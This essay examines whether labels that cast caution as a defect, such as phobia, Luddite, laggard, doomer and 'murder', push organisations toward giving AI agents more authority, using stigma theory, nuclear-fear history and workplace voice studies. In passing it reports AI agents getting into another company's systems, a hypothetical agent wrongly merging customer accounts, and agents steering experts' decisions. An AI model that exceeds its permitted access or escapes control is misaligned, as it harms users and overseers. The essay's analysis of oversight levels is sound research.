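# How Rhetoric That Treats Caution as a Defect Affects Decisions to Give AI Systems Authority

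## Using AI, giving it authority, and the place of caution

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running commands or sending messages, as well as answering questions. Any organisation that uses one has to decide which actions it may take without asking. Suppose the engineers of an online shop must decide whether their agent may change the live customer database, which holds real people's addresses, orders and refunds, without an engineer approving each change. One engineer wants to wait three months. Her colleagues may answer that the agent has made no serious mistake so far, or that a backup would undo one. They may also say that she is scared of progress. That remark contains no information about the database, but it might still affect the team's decision. Whether talk that treats caution as a personal defect changes how much authority people give to AI systems is an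 empirical question, and answering it requires some care with terms.

### Adoption and authority

Everyone on this team wants to keep using the agent, so they agree on adoption, which means using an AI system for some task, whoever makes the final decision. They disagree about authority, which is permission for an AI system to act or decide without a person approving each step. An organisation can use AI for nearly everything while giving it almost no authority. *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) draws on interviews in which several safety-critical organisations let AI complete code only inside components that people had defined, while one company let agents help write requirements, code and tests, and even analyse legal documents, with people mostly overseeing. Authority also varied within organisations. One used autonomous agents to reverse-engineer its old software but kept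 high-stakes architectural decisions with people. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the coding agent Claude Code, describes a similar split, in which users decide what to build and the agent decides how.

So evidence of pressure to use AI does not by itself show pressure to give it authority. A manager who insists that every engineer use the agent daily raises adoption but may leave the database permissions unchanged.

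An agent's capability also does not settle how much authority it should have. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats an agent's autonomy, roughly how far its developers design it to work without its user, as a deliberate choice separate from its capability. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a mediocre one can run unattended on a narrow job. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) applies the same idea to permissions, arguing that evidence can support an action without entitling the system to take it, however confident the model may be. The shop's agent may be right that two customer records belong to one person, but whether it may merge them depends on who has to answer to the customer if it is wrong. Still, a long run of correct changes is a good reason to give the agent more authority, and the colleagues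 who cite its record are making the right kind of argument.

Authority comes in degrees, and for most purposes four are enough.

| Level of authority | What the agent does with a change to the database | What the engineer does |
|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Drafts the change | Decides, and makes the change herself |
| Acts after approval | Makes the change once an engineer has agreed | Says yes or no to each change |
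| Acts unless stopped | Announces the change and makes it after, say, ten minutes | Can halt it in that time |
| Acts alone | Makes the change | Can read the log afterwards |

Letting an agent act unless someone stops it, rather than only after someone approves, is a larger step than it looks, because changes that nobody reviews then go through instead of being held back.

Finer scales exist. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale for remotely operated undersea equipment. It adopts the five levels of Feng and colleagues, which are named after the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver, and observer. The name "approver" is easy to misread, because at that level the agent needs the user's approval only in specified risky situations and otherwise proceeds. This gives it much more authority than acting after approval does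 in the table above.

An agent's formal level of authority can also overstate how much the person decides. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code. The experimenters randomly assigned the agent an option to favour, and the analysts went with that option 86% of the time. An agent that formally only suggests may therefore come close to deciding. The result is a limited guide to the database case, because judgement calls of this kind often have more than one reasonable answer, and following an adviser among reasonable answers is less worrying than approving a deletion without scrutiny. Still, a team cannot tell from its settings page how authority is really divided between the person and the agent.

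Nor must a team choose one level for everything. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) recommends permissions that name the allowed operations, for instance read-only access to particular rows. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) gives the general form of such an arrangement, which it calls a delegation envelope: people approve a rule in advance and the agent acts freely inside it, asks at its boundary, and outside it either refers the matter upwards or does nothing. In the version that allows for uncertainty, the agent may take an action *a* when

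Pr(*a* meets all the conditions) ≥ α(R(*a*)).

The conditions concern what the request meant, whether the evidence supports the action, whether the agent has followed the procedure and whether the institution permits it. R(*a*) measures how severe the action is, and α is a threshold that never falls as severity rises. In the shop example, with invented numbers, the agent might correct a postcode when it is 95% sure that all the conditions hold, but delete an account only when it is 99.9% sure. Somebody has to choose α and rate the severity, so a team that feels pressure to move faster can lower the threshold without changing the wording of the rule.

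### Misses and false alarms

Suppose the team lets the agent act alone, and the agent merges the accounts of two customers who share a name. Each can now read the other's orders. This is a miss, which means going ahead with something that turns out to be dangerous. The harm is not trivial. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) rates the harm from an agent's actions on a scale from 0 to 10, and it rates deleting rows from a production database (one that a live service depends on) at 7.

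If the team keeps approval for three months and the agent would have made no serious error in that time, the delay was a false alarm, meaning that the team held back something that would have been safe. The delay still does harm, because engineers spend their afternoons approving corrected postcodes while parcels go to old addresses, and they don't build what they otherwise would have. Anthropic reports that, among its business customers, users who let an automated check replace most approvals submit about 25% more code changes, although people who choose that setting may well have been busier to begin with.

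Misses are much easier to see than false alarms, because a miss has a date and a victim, and often somebody writes a report on it. A false alarm leaves almost no evidence, because nobody saw what the agent would have done in three months of working alone. This makes it easy to underestimate what is lost through caution. It is also easy to underestimate the risk of going ahead, because a team that did so and saw no accident for a year may have had a safe agent or may have been lucky.

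With the same agent and the same knowledge, a stricter rule brings fewer misses but more false alarms, and a looser rule does the reverse. How strict the rule should be depends on how likely harm is and how bad each kind of error would be, so a deletion that no backup covers needs a stricter rule than a change to a postcode that anyone can correct the next day. To reduce both kinds of error, the team must get better at telling safe changes from dangerous ones, for example by running the agent on a copy of the database and checking what it did. The cautious engineer's three months are worth a good deal if the team uses them for this kind of work, but very little if it merely waits.

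### Stigma and criticism

Her colleagues can tell her that she is wrong about the backups or that she is scared. The sociologist Erving Goffman's *Stigma* (1963) helps describe the difference. Goffman defines a stigma as an attribute that is "deeply discrediting" and that reduces its bearer, in other people's minds, "from a whole and usual person to a tainted, discounted one". One type is blemishes of individual character, which include weak will and rigid beliefs. Fearfulness about technology would fit fairly easily in this category.

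Criticism addresses a claim, while stigma discredits the speaker and leaves the claim unanswered. If a colleague says that restoring the database takes an hour and not a day, the engineer can time it and find out who is mistaken. If the colleague calls her timid instead, he may be right about her, but the database takes just as long to restore. Tone doesn't reliably distinguish the two, since criticism can be brutal and a stigmatising remark can be friendly. Such a remark is also hard to answer because, as Goffman noticed, others may take a defensive response as a direct expression of the defect, so the engineer may seem more afraid the longer she argues that she isn't.

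When colleagues can't check a claim themselves, facts about the person making it are some evidence of whether it's true. If she has predicted disaster at each of the last twenty releases and none has come, they may reasonably give her next prediction less weight. She can respond to that criticism by disputing the record, but a label such as "blocker" doesn't give her a record to dispute.

Later writers defined stigma more exactly, and one of their disagreements matters for the question about AI. According to Link and Phelan (2001), in *Conceptualizing Stigma*, stigma exists when people label a difference, link it to a negative stereotype, separate "us" from "them", and thereby cause the labelled people to lose status and suffer discrimination, all of which requires power. Andersen, Varga and Folker (2022), in *On the definition of stigma*, remove the loss of status and the discrimination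 from the definition. They argue that listing loss of status is redundant if it follows logically from labelling and stereotyping, and that it can't be a necessary condition if it follows only sometimes. Their definition is more useful for studying rhetoric because it lets researchers identify stigma in how people talk without assuming a loss, so they have to measure whether the talk causes one.

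Both definitions keep the condition that stigma requires power. In an example that Andersen and colleagues take from Link and Phelan, psychiatric patients may call their clinicians "pill pushers", but the clinicians do not become a stigmatised group because the patients lack the power to do them much harm with the label. In the shop, "blocker" is an annoyance when a new colleague says it, but it may amount to stigma when it comes from the manager who sets her pay. Stigma can also fall on either side, since where opponents of AI hold the power, others may discount a person who uses or builds an AI system. Stigma is also a matter of degree, and an engineer whose colleagues think her timid has lost far less than most of the people in Goffman's book.

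### From a way of speaking to an outcome

Safety culture is the set of shared habits and rules that determine whether an organisation notices, reports and acts on danger. In the shop, it affects whether the engineer's worry about merged accounts reaches the person who sets the permissions, and what that person then does.

Talk that stigmatises caution could weaken a safety culture and widen the authority of AI systems. People who hear such talk may expect to be penalised for being cautious, so they stay silent or comply. The organisation hears no objection and sets a rule or target that gives an AI system more authority, which may turn out well or badly. Each step is plausible, but each needs its own evidence.

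The penalty for caution is any loss of standing, pay, job or influence that a person expects for urging delay or refusal. To show that rhetoric against caution creates this expectation, researchers would have to find that people who hear it expect a larger loss than comparable people who do not, ideally in an experiment that assigns the wording at random. A collection of scornful quotations would not establish this effect. To show that the expected penalty keeps people silent, researchers need to know what people thought as well as what they said, perhaps by comparing an anonymous poll of the team before the meeting with the minutes afterwards. Otherwise, they could not tell whether the engineer said nothing because she feared for her position or because the argument about backups had persuaded her.

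It is harder to show that silence changed a rule. The evidence would have to suggest that the organisation would probably have decided differently if it had heard the objection, and some organisations hear objections and go ahead anyway. The order of events also matters, since a manager may set the target first and use scornful language later to defend it. To show that a rule led to wider authority, a researcher would check whether the agent's permissions changed from acting after approval to acting alone. Figures on how many employees use AI would not show this, because they measure adoption. To judge the outcome, the researcher would compare organisations that widened authority with similar ones that did not, and would count false alarms as well as misses. Wider authority might turn out to have been the right decision, even where the talk that helped bring it about was unfair.

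The full sequence is less likely to hold than any single step. If each of the five steps held in seven cases out of ten, independently of the others, all five would hold in about one case in six. But rhetoric can also have this effect without every step occurring. A director who sincerely believes that caution is cowardice may give the agent control of the database even though nobody has fallen silent.

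People can also give AI systems more authority for reasons unrelated to rhetoric. Anthropic changed Claude Code to require fewer approvals by default, on the grounds that users were already approving 97% of requests and that its automated check had caught more dangerous commands in testing than human reviewers had. The company still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

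The most obvious rival explanation is that agents have become better. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report from the evaluation organisation METR, presents evidence that public models are quickly getting better at work that matters for AI research, and that their abilities are getting harder to measure. METR had earlier found that the length of the tasks leading models can complete, measured by the time a person needs for them, was doubling every four months. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that some abilities are still growing exponentially, but that judgement lags behind coding. AI models designed evaluations for METR's staff, who considered none of them useful. Organisations will therefore face the shop's decision repeatedly, with agents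 that can do more each time and whose judgement may not have kept pace.

The same speed makes the effect of rhetoric hard to isolate. When a strong new model comes out, people have a sound reason to loosen permissions, and enthusiasts have an occasion to mock those who hesitate. The mockery and the looser permissions could therefore appear together without either causing the other. Researchers could separate the effect of the rhetoric from that of the model by comparing teams that have the same agent in the same month but hear different things about caution.

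## How caution is described as a defect

Enthusiasts for new technologies have called people who hesitate over them ill, backward, obstructive, cultish and even guilty of murder. These labels invite different responses, such as treating people who are called ill or working around those who are called obstructive. Neither response requires anyone to find out whether these people are right about the danger.

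### Illness

In the early 1980s, as computers reached schools and offices, psychologists and teachers began to write about "computerphobia". Timothy Jay's early definition, from 1981, included fear of computers, reluctance to talk or even think about them, and hostile thoughts about them. Someone who dreads touching a keyboard has a problem that patient teaching may cure. But hostile thoughts are a poor symptom because a person can have good reason for them, as a typist does if she has worked out that her employer will use the new machine to count her keystrokes. "Technophobia" is even vaguer, because it doesn't specify which technology a person fears or what she expects it to do.

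Robert DuPont, an American psychiatrist who ran a phobia clinic, described fear of nuclear power as a phobia. At a journalist's request, he watched 13 hours of television news on the subject, covering 11 years. In an interview, Frontline's *Dr. Robert DuPont*, he recalled that the coverage was basically a "what if" story, about things that had almost happened or could happen. *‘Nuclear fear a phobia’* (1984), in The Press, reported that the US Energy Department had agreed to pay him $85,000 to see whether people could overcome such fears, which he called widespread and irrational.

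DuPont attributed the fear of nuclear power to four features that make people fear any hazard more: it could kill many people at once, somebody else controls it, it is unfamiliar, and they see no need for it. He thought its safety record was outstanding, inferred that the record could not justify so much fear, and concluded that the fear was a phobia. His argument depends mostly on the first inference. A good record over a few decades is strong evidence about common accidents but weaker evidence about very rare ones, which were what most opponents worried about.

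Levi and Holder (1986), in *Nuclear Power*, tested the diagnosis by surveying 210 students about the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant. Attitudes to nuclear power were not significantly related to anxiety about ageing, dependency or death, and those who had protested were less anxious about dependency than the others. Students who accepted nuclear plants were more likely to believe the experts' safety evaluations. Levi and Holder (1988), in *Psychological Factors in the Nuclear Power Controversy*, surveyed 289 undergraduates near a nuclear plant and found that supporters and opponents were equally knowledgeable about the subject and did not differ on emotional measures. Opponents were more afraid of safety problems at the plant, and supporters trusted officials more.

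These results are evidence against the idea that opponents were generally anxious or ignorant. They are weaker evidence against a phobia in the strict sense, because a man who is terrified of lifts may be calm about death. Still, a phobia is hard to distinguish from an ordinary belief that the plant is unsafe, which would also make people afraid of it. The two sides also differed in how much they trusted officials, and this would have been more useful to argue about, because they could have examined how honest the officials had been in the past.

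### Backwardness

The original Luddites were English textile workers. In 1811 framework knitters in Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on hand-operated frames, began to break the frames of employers who cut wages, hired people without an apprenticeship or turned out shoddy goods. They claimed to follow a leader called Ned Ludd, who almost certainly never existed. The knitters worked with machines every day, and the stocking frame was already more than two hundred years old. But in Yorkshire, men who finished woollen cloth by hand attacked machines that were replacing them, and crowds in Lancashire attacked power looms. The Luddites had no single view of machinery, and mostly wanted to protect their wages and the customs of their trades at a time when the law forbade them to form unions.

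The government sent about 12,000 troops to the affected counties, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking punishable by death. In January 1813 the authorities at York hanged 17 men, and courts transported others to Australia. The last major attacks came in 1816. "Luddite" became a general insult much later. In his 1959 lecture *The Two Cultures*, C. P. Snow called literary intellectuals "natural Luddites", and by the 1960s people were using the word for anyone who resisted automation.

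People who call someone a Luddite today are arguing by analogy that the person is wrong, because the Luddites opposed machines that made the country rich. The analogy has some merit, since later generations gained enormously from cheap cloth and would have missed out on it if the machines had been permanently banned. But the Luddites were mainly predicting what would happen to knitters, and their great-grandchildren's wealth doesn't show that they were mistaken.

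"Laggard" has a more scholarly origin in Everett Rogers's *Diffusion of Innovations* (third edition, 1983), a standard work on how new ideas and products spread. The book sorts people by when they adopt an innovation. If the times of adoption follow a bell curve with mean *m* and standard deviation *s*, the innovators are those who adopt before *m* − 2*s*, about 2.5% of the total, and the laggards are those who adopt after *m* + *s*, about 16%. Readers supply the judgement that laggards are at fault, because the category is based only on when people adopt. Every innovation that spreads in this way therefore has about 16% laggards, whether it is an excellent seed or a harmful drug.

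Rogers warned his own field about "pro-innovation bias", the assumption that everybody should adopt an innovation quickly and that nobody should alter or reject it. He traced the bias partly to funding, because organisations that promote innovations paid for much of the research. It also arose because successful innovations leave a record of adoption to study, while rejected ones leave little. An influential early study concerned hybrid corn, which was profitable for every Iowa farmer in the study. Most of the innovations that researchers studied later were not profitable for every adopter.

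The most harmful case Rogers describes is bottle feeding in poor countries. Manufacturers of infant formula advertised bottle feeding as the modern choice, and in many countries the share of babies fed this way rose from 5% to more than half. Families who could not afford enough powder diluted it, and many had no clean water to mix it with, so babies fell ill with diarrhoea and often died. A mother in those conditions who was late to adopt the bottle was protecting her child, whatever her reasons. People who held out against seat belts, by contrast, were running a needless risk. Seat belt use in the United States had levelled off at 20–25% when Rogers wrote.

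Rogers kept the word "laggard" because he thought any substitute would soon sound just as bad, and he described the laggard's attention as "fixed on the rear-view mirror". He also thought it a mistake to blame such people, who often have little money and can't afford a failure. Blaming them can make them even less likely to adopt an innovation, because promoters who assume that late adopters will refuse stop visiting them, which leaves them without information or help. A company could do the same to its hesitant staff by leaving them out of the training.

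### Obstruction and cults

Calling someone a "blocker" or a "naysayer" describes them by their effect on someone else's plan, and so implies that the plan should go ahead. In his letter *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, the computer scientist Andrew Ng writes of an "anti-AI coalition" and its efforts to "block progress". The coalition is wrong by definition if whatever it opposes counts as progress.

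But Ng's letter also makes an argument against organisations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI. He respects people who sincerely fear human extinction, though he disagrees with them. He cites a study by a British group that found warnings of extinction had largely failed, while warnings about warfare and the environment worked better. The study is relevant to whether such campaigners mean what they say, and Ng's test of whether their position stays consistent is reasonable. But the study doesn't show how much electricity or water a data centre uses. For that, he needs his separate claim that data centres are very efficient for the work they do.

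The charge of cultishness differs in that it attacks the agreement among people who are worried. In his June 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the investor Marc Andreessen wrote that concern about AI risk had developed into a cult. If so, the number of believers would mean little, since people who all learned a belief from the same few teachers add hardly any evidence for it. This is a fair point about any close-knit group, including a group of investors, and one can check it by asking whether outsiders have reached the same view independently.

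Two shorter labels also treat caution as a defect. A "doomer" expects AI to end in catastrophe, and a "decel", short for decelerationist, wants to slow it down. When Andreessen published his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* in October 2023, a reporter for 404 Media called its target a straw man. The reporter said they were a big fan of technology in the abstract, but still expected people to respond with "decel". They published the piece anyway, so the prospect of the label did not deter them much in this case.

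People who worry about AI disagree about whether to use the word "doomer". Those who object to it think that it turns an estimate, which a person might revise, into an identity that she has to defend. They also say that outsiders use it most, often as a jeer, and that it has no agreed meaning: for some it requires a probability of catastrophe above 80%, while for others serious concern is enough. Those who keep using it reply that it describes a real cluster of beliefs with no other settled name. "AI safety" is too broad because it also covers people with quite different worries, and "AI pessimist" would include critics who think that AI is harmful but that talk of extinction is nonsense. The objectors seem right about careful discussion, where "people who put the chance of catastrophe above 80%" is longer but makes clear what the disagreement is about. Some people who worry about AI have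 also called their opponents "AI risk deniers", which has the same fault.

### Guilt

In his manifesto, Andreessen treated caution about AI as a moral wrong, not just a mistake. As Fortune (2023) reported, he wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that deaths AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". He assumes that AI would save lives and that slowing it would postpone this, and concludes that whoever slows it is responsible for the deaths.

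Unlike the other labels, this one rests on a claim about consequences. Delay can kill people, but the manifesto counts only one kind of death. Suppose that a system would save *b* lives a year, that a delay lasts *d* years, and that the delay lowers by *p* the probability of a disaster that would kill *L* people. On balance the delay costs lives if

*bd* > *pL*.

In an invented example, a system would save 1,000 lives a year, so a three-month delay means 250 deaths it would have prevented. If the delay also makes a disaster that would kill 10,000 people five percentage points less likely, it saves 500 lives on average and is worthwhile. If it makes the disaster only one point less likely, it saves 100 on average and is a mistake. Calling the delay "murder" adds nothing to this calculation and implies an intention to kill that hardly anyone on either side has.

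In a second article the next day, Fortune (2023) asked about the lives that AI might end and whether anyone was seriously calling for a slowdown of AI in science and medicine. The second question is a weak reply if medical researchers depend on the same general models as everyone else, because a general slowdown would then delay their work even if nobody wanted that.

### When facts about the speaker are evidence

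The record of the cautious engineer at the online shop affects how much weight her warning deserves. Suppose that one in ten of the changes that she reviews is dangerous. What matters is how much more often she objects to dangerous changes than to safe ones:

*r* = Pr(she objects | dangerous) / Pr(she objects | safe).

A person's objection to a change multiplies the odds that the change is dangerous by *r*, the rate at which she objects to dangerous changes divided by the rate at which she objects to safe ones. If she objects to nine in ten dangerous changes and three in ten safe ones, *r* is 3, and her objection raises the probability of danger from 10% to 25%. If she is so fearful that she objects to nine in ten of both kinds, *r* is 1 and the probability stays at 10%.

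Even if her colleagues are right that her fear is irrational, that only returns them to the estimate they had before she spoke. The change is no safer, and they still have to deal with the 10%. By the same reasoning, reassurance from a colleague who approves everything is as uninformative as her alarm.

Psychologists have found biases that affect many people at once. Paul Slovic found that people judge hazards to be greater when the hazards inspire dread, seem uncontrollable and could cause a catastrophe, which is close to DuPont's account. When the US Environmental Protection Agency compared public and expert views, radioactive waste and radiation from nuclear accidents were among the public's top five health concerns, but the agency's experts did not think either deserved a high level of concern. Slovic did not conclude that the public was simply wrong. People also care about whether they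 consented to a risk and whether it falls on them fairly, which a count of expected deaths leaves out.

AI has several of the features that inspire dread, so some people probably overestimate its dangers. But familiarity can make people underestimate danger. DuPont told Frontline that nuclear plant workers had so little fear that managers had to threaten to fire them to make them complete the safety checks. He also treated drug users, whose problem he thought was too little fear, and he wanted fear to fit the facts in both cases. Engineers who work with an AI agent every day may be more like the plant workers than the frightened public.

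Explaining caution as a psychological problem is fair when the size of the danger has been established by other means. After the nuclear accident in Japan in 2011, some people in California took potassium iodide, a drug that protects the thyroid gland from radioactive iodine. In NPR's *Fear Dominates Discussions On Nuclear Power* (2011), DuPont cited them as an example of a reaction out of all proportion to the danger. His judgment was well supported, because scientists could measure how much radiation had crossed the Pacific and the amount was tiny. It was then useful to explain the fear. With a new AI agent, the size of the danger is usually in dispute, and a critic who starts by explaining the fear has already assumed that the danger is small.

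The history of an image has similar limits as evidence. The historian Spencer Weart found that the plots and pictures of nuclear disaster closely resemble disaster stories from before the nuclear age, as Crease describes in *Nuclear fear revisited*. This resemblance helps explain why such fears spread so readily, but it can't be used to judge the condition of a particular reactor.

### AI alarm as a moral panic

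The most developed version of the diagnosis treats alarm about AI as a fault of a whole society. The sociologist Stanley Cohen described a moral panic as a process in which the media exaggerate a minor incident, public figures condemn a group as a threat to society, experts offer remedies, and the resulting controls outlast the fear. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) argues that alarm about AI follows this pattern with two changes. The people who spread it include the heads and chief scientists of the companies that build AI, and its target is an imagined, all-powerful machine instead of a marginal group.

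Some critics of warnings about AI think the companies that make it gain from the alarm. A product that could destroy civilisation must be very powerful, so the warning also advertises it. Fear of a future machine draws attention away from present harms, such as pollution from data centres and the use of artists' work without permission. It can also justify expensive licensing rules that large companies can afford and small competitors can't. These objections rest on a point about the term "AI", which covers many unrelated systems. When people treat it as one thing with a will of its own, they lose sight of the companies and managers who made the decisions. Luccioni and LaCroix cite an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. In their view, talk of "rogue" agents made a company's security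 failure look like a quirk of the technology.

Much of this is persuasive as an account of who benefits, but it is less convincing as an argument that the alarm is excessive. A moral panic is outrage that far exceeds the objective harm, so identifying one requires knowing the harm. Researchers can make that comparison for harms that have already happened, such as those of AI companions, and Luccioni and LaCroix report that early fears often proved exaggerated. For a catastrophe that has not happened, the comparison depends on a forecast, which the two sides dispute. Systems of this kind do not exist yet, but that is less reassuring given how fast METR finds the abilities of public models are growing.

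Commercial motives do not explain all of the alarm. Luccioni and LaCroix themselves note that some of the field's most respected researchers have warned of existential risk, and that thousands of researchers and policymakers signed some of the letters calling for a pause. Many signatories had no product to sell. A company that stresses danger also risks frightening voters into asking for a ban. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's security may have failed, and its agents may also have done something nobody intended. A company that gives an agent authority needs to guard against both.

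*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) uses a group of language models to break down the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast into premises, and compares optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, the two sides differed mainly over forecasts and over what causes what. For example, the computer scientists Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how quickly it will advance and whether people could recover from a failure. One podcast is a narrow sample, and the reasons people give in public may not be their actual reasons. Even so, if the dispute is about forecasts and causes, showing that a speaker profits from her view does not settle it.

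The moral panic argument is strongest against vague warnings such as "AI is dangerous" and has very little force against specific ones such as "this agent may merge the accounts of two customers with the same name", which specifies the system, the action and the people harmed.

### Stigma against people who build and use AI

People who use AI can suffer the same treatment. Luccioni and LaCroix describe "witch hunts" in which amateurs search writers' work for signs of AI, and suspected writers have lost book deals, places on prize lists and jobs. The accusations have fallen disproportionately on Black and other nonwhite authors, and software that claims to detect AI text is biased against non-native English speakers. This is stigma in the full sense, because the accused lose status and others have the power to impose that loss. Some of the criticism is fair, since a writer who promises a publisher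 her own work and delivers a machine's has broken her word. But the accusation often rests on style alone, and a writer who never used AI can't easily prove that she didn't.

Such hostility may also make AI less safe to use. An employee who expects contempt for using an AI system has a reason to hide it, and if they do, nobody checks what the system did.

People who build AI are also targets. In 2023, people concerned about AI began to discuss how moral stigma could slow its development where regulation might not. They reasoned that if working on AI became shameful enough, talented researchers would leave, investors and suppliers would withdraw, and laws would follow. This would likely have serious side effects, because the first researchers to leave would be those who care most about how others judge their conduct, and the companies would keep the rest.

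Activists threw acid-filled balloons at a data centre under construction in Amsterdam, and vandals at Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, left the message "BURN THE DATA CENTERS". "Extremist" is a fair description of people who do or urge such things, but it becomes a problem when officials apply it to all critics of AI. After US intelligence documents warned of "anti-tech violent extremist activity", Jacobin's *Critics of AI Aren’t Anti-Tech Extremists* (July 2026) argued that the category now includes people who worry about water supplies, surveillance or their jobs.

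### Evidence on the labels themselves

Whether such labels are accurate and whether they change decisions are separate questions. Levi and Holder tested whether "nuclear phobia" was true of opponents, but did not examine whether hearing the term made anyone keep quiet. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) come closer to measuring how people talk about AI in *Method, Mind, and Morality*. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. They found three main debates through which people make sense of AI, one of which includes whether to slow it down or speed it up.

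That shows that the choice between speed and caution is a prominent way of thinking about AI, so labels for the two camps have many chances to spread. But Anthis and colleagues were building a theory, not testing a hypothesis, and a person can describe the debate as one between speed and caution without insulting anybody. Neither study can show that an engineer who hears her manager mock "doomers" becomes less willing to object. The closest evidence comes from research on why employees in general keep their worries to themselves.

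## Why people who see a danger stay quiet, and what their silence costs

Organisational psychologists use "voice" to mean speaking up at work when nobody requires it. Promotive voice means suggesting an improvement, and prohibitive voice means warning that a practice may do harm. An engineer at the online shop who suggests a quicker way to check the agent's changes is using promotive voice, while her colleague who warns against letting the agent into the live database is using prohibitive voice. *Speaking up and moving up* (2019) describes how voice can raise an employee's status, although employees often fear it will lower it. But warnings seem to raise status less than suggestions do.

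### What a warning does to a person's standing

McClean, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Consequences of Voice*, followed all 36 teams in a military skills competition at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They surveyed the cadets three months before the competition, ten days before and right after, and 174 of the 324 eligible cadets completed all three surveys. Cadets rated how much they themselves spoke up in each way and rated their teammates' status. At the end, each cadet ranked the teammates they would want as a future leader.

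Cadets who proposed improvements had higher status. Psych Safety's *The Social Consequences of Voice*, a summary of the study for practitioners, gives a coefficient of 0.17 for this "promotive voice" (p < 0.01), so one more point of voice went with roughly 0.17 more points of status. The coefficient for prohibitive voice, which means warning about problems, was 0.10, just short of the usual standard of significance (p = 0.07). Promotive voice was associated with higher status only among men, whose coefficient was 0.47. The coefficient for women was −0.08, which is indistinguishable from zero.

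The researchers then ran an experiment in which 196 adults heard a member of an insurance sales team either propose a new sales script or ask the team to drop the current one. The speaker was named either Eric or Erica. When the speaker proposed a new script, participants gave Eric an average status rating of 3.95 and Erica 3.58. When the speaker asked the team to drop the current script, the name made no difference to the rating.

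This is some evidence that warnings go unrewarded, but not that they are punished. The cadets who warned did not lose status, and the two coefficients are close enough that chance could explain the gap. Asking a team to drop a sales script is also very different from telling it that customers may be able to read each other's orders. The study supports the conclusion that an ambitious man at West Point did better to spend his time on proposals than on warnings. That alone could reduce the number of warnings, even if nobody resented them.

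The evidence that employees actually lose something by giving warnings comes from *A Meta-Analysis of Voice and Its Promotive and Prohibitive Forms*, by Chamberlin, Newton and Lepine, which pools the results of many earlier studies. Employees who suggested improvements (promotive voice) tended to have better job performance, and those who warned of problems (prohibitive voice) tended to have worse. The correlation can't show why. Managers may mark down employees who bring bad news, but employees who are struggling may also run into more problems and complain about them more, and a badly run department would produce both poor performance and plenty to warn about.

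Warning others may also be unpleasant before anyone has reacted. *The Social Aftershocks of Voice*, which combines two experiments with a daily study of pairs of coworkers, found that people felt proud after proposing something but anxious after warning of something, because they did not know how others would take the warning.

Position also affects who gives warnings and whose warnings leaders notice. In *Who says there's a problem?*, MacMillan, Hurst and colleagues (2020) studied 55 leaders and 214 of their employees, looking at specific messages instead of relying on leaders' memories of who tends to speak up. Only employees who were of higher rank or strongly focused on avoiding losses at work were likely to give priority to warnings. Employees on good terms with their leader warned less, perhaps to protect the relationship, although the researchers had expected them to warn more because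 they had less to fear. Leaders took most interest in warnings from high-ranking people they were not close to. A junior engineer who gets on well with her manager may therefore be unlikely to warn, and her manager may be unlikely to pay attention if she does. MacMillan and colleagues conclude that organisations may have "opaque zones" where both are true.

These studies make it plausible that people who want to urge delay expect to gain little, and perhaps to lose something, by doing so. None of the studies concerned AI, and none varied how people talked about caution, so they don't show whether scornful talk strengthens that expectation.

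### When everyone doubts and nobody says so

A group can also fall silent because its members misjudge what the others think, which psychologists call pluralistic ignorance. The blogger Voss (2026) applies the term to people who keep quiet about using AI at work because each believes that the others don't use it. Doubts about AI could stay hidden in the same way. Suppose that all five engineers at the shop privately want three months of testing. Each hears a joke about people who are scared of progress, notices that nobody objects, and concludes that the other four don't want to wait. The team then gives the agent access without the testing that all five wanted.

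The joke can keep the engineers quiet even if none of them fears a penalty, because it is the only public evidence of what the group thinks. This is one way a passing remark could have an effect out of proportion to the speaker's power. The effect is also fragile, since one engineer who admits her doubts may find that four colleagues share them.

### Surveys of silence about AI

Two surveys from 2026 asked workers about AI directly. Writer, a company that sells AI systems to businesses, ran the larger one with the research firm Workplace Intelligence. According to HRreview's *Employees 'stay silent' over harmful AI errors at work*, 28% of employees had seen an AI tool at work produce something dangerously wrong, unethical or biased. Three in ten did not feel safe reporting harmful AI behaviour internally, for fear of retaliation. Yet 90% of executives believed employees were comfortable raising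 such concerns.

HRreview places the respondents in the UK, but Writer's *AI adoption in the enterprise* (2026) lists five countries. The survey sampled 1,200 top executives and 1,200 employees, and Writer's *Enterprise AI adoption in 2026* (2026) describes the employees as non-technical people who already use AI at work. The survey therefore missed the engineers who set an agent's permissions and anyone who had declined to use AI. Workplace Intelligence's *Case Study* dates the fieldwork to between 17 December 2025 and 25 January 2026, so the answers predate the newest agents.

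The numbers only partly support the headline. People who feel unsafe about reporting may still report problems, and the 30% who felt unsafe may not be the people who had seen something go wrong. The executives' answers also don't flatly contradict the employees' answers. If seven in ten employees feel safe, an executive who thinks that staff are generally comfortable is right about most of them, but she overlooks a large minority. Writer also has an interest in the result, because it sells companies a way to control their use of AI centrally. Some of its figures are hard to reconcile, such as the share of executives who couldn't stop a rogue agent, which it puts at 35% in one place and 23% in another.

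The report on the survey warned that pressure to embrace AI could discourage people from speaking up if they feared looking resistant to innovation. Judging by HRreview's account, the survey did not measure this effect.

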